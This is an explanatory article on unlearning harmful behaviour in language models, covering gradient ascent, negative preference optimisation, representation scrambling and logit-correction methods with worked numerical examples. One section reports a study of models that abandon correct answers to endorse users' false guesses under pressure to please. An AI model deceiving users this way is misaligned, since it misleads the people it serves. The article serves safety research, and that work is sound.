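# Unlearning harmful behaviour in language models by editing logits or by training the weights

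## What it means to unlearn a harmful behaviour

Machine unlearning means trying to remove something an AI model learned in training, without training a new model from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work addressed a legal problem. European data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, which the company may already have used to train a model. Researchers have since extended the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the target may be a copyrighted book, knowledge useful for building weapons, or a behaviour such as abusing users or helping them plan crimes.

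There are two main ways to unlearn a harmful behaviour. Gradient-based unlearning trains the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. Logit-level unlearning leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the scores the model gives to possible next words as it generates text. Both depend on how a model uses those scores to choose a word.

### How a language model chooses the next word

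A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, including a negative one. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

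Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Software then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

After the words "You are such a", a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of only three tokens, "friend", "idiot" and "mess", gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities, with 24.5% for "idiot". During training, the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicted the training text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the sentence in the training text ends with "idiot", the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. If the model had given "idiot" a probability of 90%, the loss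 would have been about 0.11.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and a gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The slopes with respect to the logits are simple. For the token that really came next, the slope is its probability minus 1; for any other token it is just the probability. If a step of size 1 could act on the logits directly, it would have this effect:

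| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friend | 2.00 | 66.5% | 1.34 | 36% |
| idiot | 1.00 | 24.5% | 1.76 | 55% |
| mess | 0.00 | 9.0% | −0.09 | 9% |

Real training changes the weights, which changes the logits. The model uses the same weights for every text, so the logits change after "You are such a" and also after other texts, where the size of the change is hard to predict.

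This procedure is designed to make a model predict all of its training text, whether or not the text is toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reported that about 0.6% of the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, were toxic, even though C4's makers had already screened it with a list of swear words and slurs. That is still a great many documents, and a model that lowers its loss on them learns some of the structure of toxic language. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had found that further training made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still lead them to produce it. The paper raised the question of whether a language model can ever fully "forget" what it learned from such data.

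### The definition by retraining

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the rest. The usual standard for unlearning compares the altered model with a hypothetical retrained model, which the same training procedure would have produced from the retain set alone. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the two models are indistinguishable.

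Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so the formal version compares probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it in its common form. For every set R of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

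The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. When both are zero, the two procedures produce exactly the same spread of models.

Few people can afford to retrain a large language model for the comparison, and outsiders rarely have the training data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the looser goal that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. In practice, the retain set is only a sample of texts that represents everything the model should still know and do.

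Under the strict definition, a retrained model may still handle the forgotten examples well because it learned the same thing from others. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. A model retrained without two of the circles and one of the stars still gets those circles right but fails on the star. They call removing the influence of specific examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole pattern, which they define by all the training examples that show the behaviour. The forget set is only a representative part of those examples, and the model to match is one trained on none of them.

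On this account, an unlearning method has to generalise from the examples it is given, much as learning does. Triantafillou and colleagues point to earlier experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods designed to remove listed examples failed badly when the researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

### Texts, knowledge and behaviour

The definition fits best when the target is a particular record or text, but even then the forget set is hard to draw up. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Exact five-word matches covered 94.2% of the song, and the matching passages were spread over at least 147 documents. Elsewhere, the same lyrics appeared in a Python file and a restaurant review. A recent song by The Weeknd had partial matches in text older than the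 song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

After unlearning, a model should no longer recite a book but should still be able to answer that Harry Potter sleeps in the cupboard under the stairs. In one experiment, six models unlearned 50 works at a time, using forget sets built with an ordinary keyword search over a pretraining corpus. The number of passages the models could recite from those works fell by 21.4% on average, but it fell by 23.4% for works they were supposed to keep. The search had found text related to the request without isolating what the request was about.

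Hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate. Developers could in principle leave papers on making a virus more dangerous out of the training data, but a model may also assemble such knowledge from textbooks that are individually harmless, as the commenter aog pointed out under scasper's essay *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023). Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removal works on discrete pieces of data before training and cannot remove a pattern that a model has inferred across many of them. Facts also imply other facts, so somebody has to decide how far the deletion extends. The target is still information, though, so a tester can ask the model questions about it.

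A behaviour is something a model does with what it knows. In the essay, scasper separates facts from skills and from "tendencies", such as dishonesty, and suspects that they may call for different methods. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau later found in experiments that unlearning toxic language needs a different training objective from unlearning dangerous knowledge (*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, 2026).

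The definition by retraining requires a forget set, and nobody can write one down for a tendency such as insulting people. Forum quarrels would surely belong in it, but novels, court transcripts, histories of racism and dictionaries also contain insults, and most of them are not insulting anyone. Compliance with harmful requests is even harder to trace to particular documents. A chatbot may help with a burglary because its makers trained it to be helpful in general and because it knows something about locks, and no set of burglary documents accounts for that combination. Triantafillou and colleagues concede much of this, noting that the full set of examples may be impossible to specify, that the forget sets in use may not come from the model's training data, and that their definition covers only behaviours for which removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful model to compare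 with.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that an imprecise forget set is a symptom of another problem. "Forget harmful behaviour" is a policy, and someone has to choose whether it covers only step-by-step instructions for a bomb or also the chemistry behind them. No dataset settles that choice. They conclude that the field should use "machine unlearning" only for the deletion of listed data and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment (making models act as people intend).

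Others have changed the definition to suit the target. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou et al., 2024) defines the forget set as any collection of undesired outputs, whatever prompt leads to them and whether or not they occurred in training. The model must not produce these outputs under any prompt, must not produce similar outputs that the set leaves out, and must answer as the original model did on everything else. This definition no longer compares the model with a retrained one. It sets requirements only on outputs, and since nobody can test every prompt, any judgement of success depends on the prompts tested.

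### A model that can explain an insult

Has a model unlearned insulting if it no longer insults anybody but can still say what an insult is, recognise one in a message and explain why it hurts?

By the retraining standard, the model probably has not unlearned the behaviour. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made a model less likely to generate toxic text but also less able to identify it. A model retrained without abusive text would therefore probably insult less and be worse at recognising an insult. Leaving dictionaries and histories in the training data might preserve that understanding, but the model might well work out from them how to insult. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that never saw a copyrighted image of Spiderman may still draw something that resembles him, because it generalises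 from the remaining data.

Nobody wanted the retrained model in either version, which weakens the case for treating it as the ideal that behavioural unlearning falls short of. Matching the retrained model is a stricter form of the goal when the aim is to delete a medical record, but it is a different and arguably worse goal when the aim is to stop insults. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the base model more toxic, but made the model less toxic once the researchers had steered it away from toxicity. The proposed explanation is that more exposure gives the model a cleaner internal representation of toxicity, which later correction can use.

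Deception poses the same problem, which Tang and Khanna (2026) studied experimentally in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. They examined models that answer a neutral question correctly but give a false answer when instructed to please the user. One model correctly answered that Concorde was assembled in Filton, but endorsed the user's wrong guess when under pressure to please. Lowering the probability of any particular string of text can't fix this, because unlearning has to preserve the fact and remove only the pressure's effect on the answer. Tang and Khanna therefore built the forget set from pairs of prompts containing the same question with and without pressure, and kept only the pairs where the pressure changed the model's own answer from true to false.

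Unlearning can easily remove too much. When Tang and Khanna trained the models to answer under pressure exactly as they would without it, nearly all the deception disappeared, but the models also began to ignore their instructions in general, including harmless ones, and stopped keeping secrets entrusted to them. The researchers then had the models acknowledge the pressure before answering honestly, and added legitimate uses of instructions to the retain set. Deception on new questions fell from over 50% to under 3%, and the other abilities stayed at their original level.

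The lesson also applies to insults. A model that translates a novel has to render the villain's abuse, so Tang and Khanna seem too quick to class harmful behaviours such as toxic language, unlike deception, as unwanted in every context. A retain set for insults would need examples of such translation, along with definitions and content moderation, because these abilities are closest to the one being removed.

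The abusive training data still influence the insult-free model, so it has not unlearned them. It can still be said to have unlearned the behaviour, provided that it avoids insults under prompts unlike those in the forget set and still gives the explanations. Yoon and colleagues would accept a qualified name such as "behavior unlearning" if it carries its own stated guarantee, which seems sensible. Their worry about loose use of the word "unlearning" is fair, because a test that counts only insults would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything.

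### Where the two approaches act

Gradient-based unlearning changes the model's weights. In the example above, it would take further gradient steps to make "idiot" less likely after "You are such a", and anyone who then ran the model would get the altered version. Logit-level unlearning adjusts the logits after the network computes them and before softmax turns them into probabilities. The network still computes a logit of 1 for "idiot", but a correction of, say, −2 lowers it to −1. The probability of "idiot" drops from 24.5% to about 4%, and the other two tokens share the difference in proportion to their original probabilities. Removing the correction restores the original probabilities.

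For that reason, Yoon and colleagues group logit corrections with external filters and do not count them as unlearning. Qiu and colleagues do count them as unlearning, but as a kind that takes place when the model is used rather than after training. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) classify them as methods intended to suppress rather than remove.

Refusal training also changes the weights, but it teaches the model to give a particular reply, such as "I can't help with that", to certain requests. A filter checks the model's finished text and blocks it if it looks harmful, without changing the weights or logits.

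## Gradient-based unlearning: raising the loss on harmful text

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text. The simplest way to make the model unlearn a harmful text is to train it in the opposite direction, so that the loss on that text rises. This is gradient ascent. Used alone, it soon damages everything else the model does, so most methods add a term that protects the rest. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, give the common form, a quantity that training should make as small as possible:

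−L_forget + β · L_retain

L_forget is the model's average cross-entropy loss on the forget set. Because L_forget is subtracted, minimising the whole quantity raises this loss. L_retain measures how badly the model does on the retain set. The researcher chooses β to set how much retaining matters relative to forgetting, and at β = 0 only gradient ascent remains.

L_retain comes in two common versions. Cross-entropy on the retain texts penalises the model for failing to predict the token that came next. The alternative compares the model with the frozen initial model, a copy saved before unlearning began, and penalises changes in the probabilities of all tokens. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

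KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p(i) · ln(p(i) / q(i))

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token. The divergence is zero when the models give every token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more.

### Why gradient ascent runs away

The model learned the forget set by gradient descent, so gradient ascent should roughly undo the learning, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) objects that ascent is not the inverse of training, because the result of training depends on the path it took. Even the three-token example shows this. One descent step raised the probability of "idiot" after "You are such a" from 24.5% to 55%, but one ascent step of the same size lowers it only to 36%, because the slopes at 55% differ from those at 24.5%. In a real model, the steps to be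 undone were also followed by many steps on other texts.

A more serious problem is that ascent has no natural end. The slopes of the loss with respect to the logits, already used in the three-token example, show why. They come from writing the loss for a single token as

L = −z_target + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The slope of the second term with respect to any logit z_i is that token's probability p(i). The first term contributes −1 for the target token and nothing for the others. So

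∂L/∂z_i = p(i) − y(i)

where y(i) is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token, a pattern known as a one-hot target. Descent raises the target's logit by 1 − p, which shrinks to nothing as the model becomes sure of the token. Ordinary training therefore slows down by itself once the model has learned a text. Ascent lowers the target's logit by the same amount, 1 − p, but now p is falling, so the push grows towards 1 and stays there.

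Repeated ascent steps of size 1, acting directly on the logits of the example, have this effect on "idiot":

| Steps taken | Logit | Probability | Loss | Size of the next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 24.5% | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 7.6% | 2.57 | 0.92 |
| 2 | −0.68 | 1.4% | 4.25 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −1.66 | 0.2% | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −3.66 | 0.004% | 10.1 | 1.00 |

After three steps the model would produce "idiot" about once in 500 attempts, so making the word even rarer would gain little. Yet the gradient is larger than at the start, and each further step adds about 2 to the loss. The loss can keep rising forever because −ln p has no upper limit.

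In a real network, gradient ascent changes weights that the model uses for every text, so the pointless later steps cause most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler model, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of ascent steps. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a language model's general abilities collapse within tens of steps.

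The objective also doesn't specify which tokens should replace the harmful one. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the loss rises both when the target's logit falls and when the logits of other tokens rise. In the example, "friend" takes nearly all the probability only because it was ahead at the start. This helps explain why collapsed models tend to repeat a single word.

Ji and colleagues published a clear case. Their model had to forget a document about Isaac Newton, using gradient ascent with a KL term on the retain set. They asked where and when three people were born, after 1, 5 and 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training examples):

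| Epoch | Newton, in the forget set | Aristotle, in the retain set | Geoffrey Hinton, in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Says it does not know | Correct | Says it does not know |
| 10 | "Sorry Christmas Christmas Christmas…" | "384 BCE", then "Christmas" over and over | "I apologize", then "Christmas" over and over |

The word "Christmas" comes from the answer the model was supposed to forget, since Newton was born on Christmas Day. Gradient ascent lowers the word's probability where the forget document uses it, but the document contains no example of what should follow "Sorry".

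Stopping early can avoid the worst of this, but it is hard to know when to stop. On the easiest task of TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting under ascent was best at the sixth gradient step and then rapidly got worse. The best stopping point varied from task to task with no pattern they could see. The table for the Newton example shows no good stopping point, because the model had already forgotten Hinton by the time it forgot Newton.

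### A three-part loss for harmful answers

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) applied gradient ascent to harmful answers. Their forget set pairs harmful questions with harmful answers, which developers can collect from user reports or from red teaming, where testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. The examples don't have to come from the model's training data. The researchers also assume that nobody has written good answers to these questions, and much of their case for ascent depends on that assumption.

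A model without safety training gives high probability to words such as "Gun" or "Poison" when asked how to hurt people most efficiently. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on people's preferences, would need many rounds of good and bad examples to make those words less likely than harmless ones. Gradient ascent lowers their probability directly and needs only the bad examples. It takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), whereas methods that use second derivatives of the loss take too much for large models. Another argument for ascent is that a large model has enough capacity to tolerate an operation that would ruin a small classifier.

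Yao and colleagues accept nonsense as a reply to a harmful question. They reason that one harmful answer can lose a user's trust no matter how many good answers follow, so a developer with little money should stop the harmful ones first. That priority is defensible, but accepting nonsense makes the method a poor fit for anyone who can afford to write some refusals.

Their own trial of plain gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, makes the argument from capacity look weak. After about 200 batches of examples, the loss on harmful answers had passed 60, yet the model still gave harmful answers to harmful questions. After about 1,000 batches, it produced only whitespace or nonsense. By then its answers to harmless questions had also stopped making sense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated "### Answer:".

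The combination of a huge loss and persistent harm is less strange than it looks. The loss adds up over the tokens of the listed answers, so a few tokens with probabilities near zero can make it enormous. A model can also find every listed insult improbable while other insults remain likely. Yao and colleagues concluded that unlearning has to continue well after the loss shoots up, for three to five times as many batches, and that ascent therefore needs help. Their full loss has three parts:

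ε₁ · (−L_harmful) + ε₂ · L_random + ε₃ · L_normal

The three ε values are weights that the researcher chooses. L_harmful is the cross-entropy on the harmful answers, and its minus sign makes this term gradient ascent. The researchers compute it only on the answer tokens, because including the question tokens worked much less well.

L_random is the cross-entropy on mismatched answers, which Yao and colleagues obtain by pairing each harmful question with replies to unrelated, harmless questions. Training lowers this loss, so probability moves from harmful answers to fluent but irrelevant ones. They suggest that training on grammatical sentences helps preserve the model's language ability.

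L_normal is the KL divergence between the original model and the current one on harmless questions. The original model comes first in the formula, as p, so the penalty is large wherever the current model gives low probability to a token that was likely under the original. Ordinary cross-entropy on harmless answers preserved the model's abilities less well.

The harmless examples also need the same format as the harmful ones. If all the harmful examples are questions with answers and all the harmless ones are passages from books, the model can learn to react to the format alone. With these precautions, harmful answers fell from about half of replies to a few per cent, although mostly whitespace or nonsense replaced them. The other two terms only counteract the constant push of the ascent term.

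### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues changed the ascent term itself. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. For each answer, let r be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the frozen initial model. A ratio of 1 means that nothing has changed, and 0.1 means that the answer has become ten times less likely. DPO minimises

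−(1/γ) · ln σ(γ ln r_preferred − γ ln r_rejected)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and γ is a positive constant (usually written β, though it has nothing to do with the retain weight). The loss falls as the model moves towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones.

A forget set contains only rejected answers, so Zhang and colleagues removed the preferred one. With a factor of 2 for convenience, this gives the loss for negative preference optimisation (NPO), which training averages over the forget set:

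L_NPO = −(2/γ) · ln σ(−γ ln r) = (2/γ) · ln(1 + r^γ)

This loss can't fall below zero, whereas the quantity that gradient ascent minimises has no floor. Its gradient shows how the push changes. Differentiating with respect to ln r gives 2r^γ/(1 + r^γ), and ln r differs from the logarithm of the current model's probability only by a constant, because the initial model is frozen. So

gradient of L_NPO = W · (gradient for plain ascent), with W = 2r^γ / (1 + r^γ)

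At the start, r is 1 for every answer, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same step as ascent. As the model forgets an answer, r and W both fall. If the probability of "idiot" has dropped from 24.5% to 1.4%, r is about 0.06. With γ = 1, W is then 0.11, while plain ascent would still be pushing at almost full strength.

The choice of γ matters because r covers a whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose each token in a 20-token answer becomes half as likely. Then r is about one in a million, and W is almost zero with γ = 1 but still 0.4 with γ = 0.1. As γ approaches zero, W stays close to 1 for longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent.

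Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO drifts only with the logarithm of the number of steps, in the same simple setting where ascent drifts in proportion to that number. They think some drift is probably unavoidable when the aim is to reverse learning. The proof is for logistic regression with fewer forget examples than input dimensions, but their experiments on a 7-billion-weight language model showed the same contrast, with NPO levelling off where ascent collapsed.

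NPO still benefits from a retain term. Raising the weight on that term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and retained ability on TOFU, which surprised the researchers, but forgetting got worse above 2. They conjecture that the retain examples preserve the sentence patterns of a sensible answer while NPO removes the particular facts. The model would then resemble a retrained one, which would also give fluent answers with the wrong facts.

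Because every answer starts with r = 1, NPO initially pushes equally hard on all of them, however likely the model is to give them. In *CALIBURN*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) criticise NPO's dependence on a fixed copy of the initial model, and instead compare each token's current probability p with 1 − p. When the constant in their formula is 1, the weight on that token's gradient is p, so the push is strongest on the tokens the model is still likely to produce. Their method also doesn't need to keep the initial model in memory during training.

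The push may also fade too early. Under NPO it shrinks roughly as p^γ when an answer's probability p becomes small, until the retain term can offset it. Yin and colleagues compared 14 unlearning methods with retraining at three model sizes. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size, the unlearned model still favoured the forgotten answers more than the retrained one did. Some of these methods don't have a fading push, so fading can't be the whole explanation.

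### Repairs to ascent

An obvious fix is to mix normal answers into each ascent step. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) borrow from label smoothing, in which a training label gives some weight to every option instead of all of it to one. They match each forget example with several similar but safe normal examples. A single number, the smoothing rate, determines the weight on each.

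With two normal examples and a smoothing rate of −0.6, the harmful answer gets a weight of −1.4 and each normal answer gets 0.2. The negative weight makes the model unlearn the harmful answer, while the positive weights make it learn the normal ones. At a rate of zero, the normal examples have no weight and the method is plain gradient ascent.

Smoothing redirects gradient ascent, but the push against the harmful answer still doesn't fade, while the pull towards the normal answers weakens as the model learns them. Consistent with this, smoothing clearly improved forgetting on the 2.7-billion-weight OPT model, but no smoothing rate improved forgetting over plain ascent on Llama-2-7B.

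*H2DF* (2026) sets an explicit limit on how far gradient ascent raises the loss. The researcher chooses a target loss a for each forget example, and training multiplies the ascent gradient by σ((a − s)/τ), where s is the current loss and τ controls how sharply the ascent fades near the target. This factor is close to 1 when the loss is far below the target and approaches zero as the loss rises beyond it. An optional upper target brings the loss back down if it overshoots. For news articles, the target is the loss on similar articles that the model never trained on, so the forgotten articles end up about as hard to predict as unseen ones, not much harder.

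That is a more sensible aim than the highest possible loss, although a single step can still move the weights a long way. This target is harder to set for a behaviour, because an unseen news article is easy to find, but nobody has a comparable measurement of the loss that a model that doesn't insult people should have on an insult.

### Scrambling the model's activations

Representation methods act inside the network. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), trains the model to produce meaningless activations on the forget set. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

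‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + β · ‖h(x_retain) − h_initial(x_retain)‖²

averaged over the two sets. Here h is the activation at one chosen layer, u is a random direction that stays the same throughout training, and c sets the length of the target. The retain term holds the activations on other texts close to those of the frozen initial model. An early version of the method had a more meaningful target. It steered the model along the difference between its activations for "You are a novice at" a dangerous subject and "You are an expert at" it. The final version uses the random direction instead.

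A squared distance can't go below zero, so training can't lower the forget term indefinitely, as it can in gradient ascent. Dang and colleagues showed mathematically that if the steering works, the activations no longer depend on the preceding words. The logits are then partly random and the model has little confidence in any token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works poorly in later layers, where activations are often longer than c, and fixed this by scaling c to the length of the activations.

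*The WMDP Benchmark* tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks. RMU brought scores on its biology and computer questions close to chance while largely preserving general knowledge, including college biology. But it removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which provided little information about where the dangerous part of virology began.

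### What a small retain set leaves out

Every loss above that protects the model's other abilities relies on examples, and no set of examples can cover everything the model knows. In the Newton experiment, the model's knowledge of Aristotle, who was in the retain set, lasted longer than its knowledge of Hinton, who wasn't. Ji and colleagues consider this incomplete coverage one of the common objective's two basic weaknesses, along with the unlimited forget loss. The retain sets in use are small. *CURaTE* (2026) lists sets for four benchmarks that contain between 150 and 3,800 examples.

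Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines what the model forgets. The forget set is a finite list, but the model may also lose whatever the retain set doesn't protect. In one experiment, a model was trained to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L. After gradient ascent with a cross-entropy retain term, the model answered S. The word had appeared only in the forget set, so training had damaged the model's knowledge of the word as well as its knowledge of the disaster.

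More retain data does not necessarily help. *RA²* (2026) cut a retain set of 500 WikiText passages to 25, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.6% to 56.0%. MMLU is so broad that it may miss losses in specific abilities, but the experiment suggests that the choice of examples matters more than their number.

The most useful retain examples seem to be those close to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how near each retain example was to the forget set in the model's activations and found that unlearning reduced performance most on the nearest ones, so it proposes training on them more often. But *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that using a single kind of neighbour works worse than mixing several, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines neighbours with general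 text.

Peleg and colleagues wrote questions at graded distances from the forgotten event, about the shuttle itself, other shuttles and other accidents, and added questions that share only words or sentence patterns with the forget set. Training on this data improved different things for different methods. For gradient ascent with a retain term, accuracy on what the model should keep rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% before unlearning. For NPO, accuracy on the same questions fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%, but the share of target facts that at least one question could still draw out fell from 96% to 12%.

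Retain texts that are close in subject to the harmful material can also interfere with forgetting. *The WMDP Benchmark* collected harmless biology and computing texts as retain sets, but then chose WikiText because the closer texts risked teaching the model the dangerous material again. *BLUR* (2025) combined something to forget and something to keep in a single question, and common methods did badly on the part to keep.

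Yao and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, for their harmless examples. Sets like this contain little harmless text closely related to insults, such as definitions of slurs and discussions of content moderation. A model could keep its answers to such general-knowledge questions and still lose the ability to recognise abuse.

Other researchers try to do without a retain set. *SHRED* (2026) lowers selected logits in the model's own predictions and trains the model on the result, so that the original predictions replace the missing examples. *CURaTE* needs no retain data because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ji and colleagues also leave the weights unchanged. Because a model has far less to forget than to remember, they train a small second model to remember what the original should forget, then subtract its logits from those of the original.

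## Logit-level unlearning: correcting the scores during generation

To subtract one model's logits from another's, software runs both models on the same text at every step of generation. The main model produces a logit z_i for each token i. An auxiliary model, trained to behave badly, produces its own logit a_i. The corrected logit is

z′_i = z_i − α · a_i

where the developer chooses the subtraction strength α, a positive number. Generation then continues as usual, with both models reading the longer text before the next step.

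Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities, because e^(z − αa) equals e^z divided by (e^a)^α. A logit differs from the logarithm of the token's probability only by a constant that is the same for every token, and such constants drop out in softmax. So if the main model gives token i the probability p(i) and the auxiliary gives it q(i), the corrected probability is

p′(i) ∝ p(i) / q(i)^α

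where ∝ means "proportional to". Adding an auxiliary's logits multiplies by its probabilities instead. Geoffrey Hinton called this kind of combination a product of experts. In an average of several models, a token can do well because a single model gives it a high probability. In a product, one very low probability is enough to rule it out.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot for help with a burglary, and the next token can begin a harmful answer, a refusal or a neutral remark. The auxiliary gives the harmful token a probability of over 96%. With α = 0.5, the correction has this effect:

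| Next token | Main logit | Probability before | Auxiliary logit | Corrected logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3 | 67% | 4 | 1 | 21% |
| Refusal | 2 | 24% | 0 | 2 | 58% |
| Neutral | 1 | 9% | 0 | 1 | 21% |

With α = 1, the harmful token's probability would fall to 3.5%. The auxiliary gives the other two tokens the same score, so refusal stays about 2.7 times as likely as the neutral remark. Like gradient ascent, subtraction makes a token less likely without determining what replaces it, but the amount subtracted at each step is fixed, so it can't grow without limit.

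An auxiliary model that gives every token the same logit has no effect, because subtracting the same amount from each of the main model's logits leaves the differences between them unchanged. The ideal auxiliary would therefore give every token the same logit wherever the main model's output should stay the same.

Plain subtraction of a fluent auxiliary model's logits would make ordinary answers more random, because even a toxic model gives "Paris" a high logit after "The capital of France is". Suppose that the auxiliary and the main model both give three tokens logits of 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting half of the auxiliary's logits (α = 0.5) leaves 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which lowers the top token's probability from 67% to 51% even though the two models agree completely. At α = 1, all three tokens become equally likely.

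Ji and colleagues avoid this by using a reversed unlearning loss to train the auxiliary model to give flat logits outside the forget set. Most other methods use two auxiliary models and apply the difference between their logits, which cancels out what both have learned about language in general.

### Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, combined the main model with an expert, trained on text with a desired quality, and an anti-expert, trained on text with the opposite quality. The anti-expert is a toxic reference model when the aim is to avoid toxic text. With z⁺ for the expert's logits and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the rule is

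z′ = z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

or, in probabilities, p′ ∝ p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α. Liu and colleagues presented DExperts as a way to control generated text, and the survey by Qiu and colleagues later listed it among unlearning methods.

Both auxiliaries were copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on public comments that people had rated for toxicity. The anti-expert was trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no rater had. Liu and colleagues doubt that any language model can be truly free of bias, but their expert doesn't have to be. Its main purpose is to write like an online commenter, as the anti-expert does, so that the two differ mostly in toxicity.

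The correction can act on words that no list of slurs would contain. In one illustration, the toxic model gives more weight to "her" than to "his" after "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Neither word is offensive, but "her" is more likely to lead to a description of violence.

A developer without suitable non-toxic examples can use the main model as its own expert. Setting z⁺ = z gives

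z′ = (1 + α) · z − α · z⁻

If the anti-expert and the main model give the same logits, this correction leaves them unchanged, so it avoids the flattening in the example above. However, the contrast between the two models also reflects their different training text, because the main model learned from web pages and the anti-expert from comments. The generated text also became less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another model, was 52, compared with 32 for the version with a separate expert and 25 without correction.

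An expert also helps to determine what replaces the unwanted text. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment, some of the prompts were ones that it had always continued negatively. On those prompts, 4% of the continuations became positive with an anti-expert alone, and 36% with both an expert and an anti-expert. The two versions used different values of α, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap suggests that steering away from one kind of text does little to steer the model towards another. In the burglary example, adding an expert with logits of 0, 2 and 0 would raise refusal from 58% to 79%.

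Before applying the correction, DExperts also restricts the choice of tokens. It keeps the main model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 90%, and sets every other logit to minus infinity. Without this step, the ratio of two tiny probabilities could make a nonsensical token likely. For example, a garbled token might have a logit of −8 in the main model, −6 in the expert and −16 in the anti-expert. At α = 2, the correction adds 20, which raises the token's logit to 12, far above that of any sensible token.

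### Training the correction on the combined output

DExperts trains its auxiliaries without any reference to the main model. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, instead fit the correction to the model that needs it. They start with two identical copies of a small model and train only one of them:

z′ = z + α · (z_tuned − z_untuned)

At first the two copies cancel out, so the correction is zero for every text. The researchers then apply an ordinary unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent with or without a retain term, to the combined output. They update only the tuned copy and keep the main model and the untuned copy frozen.

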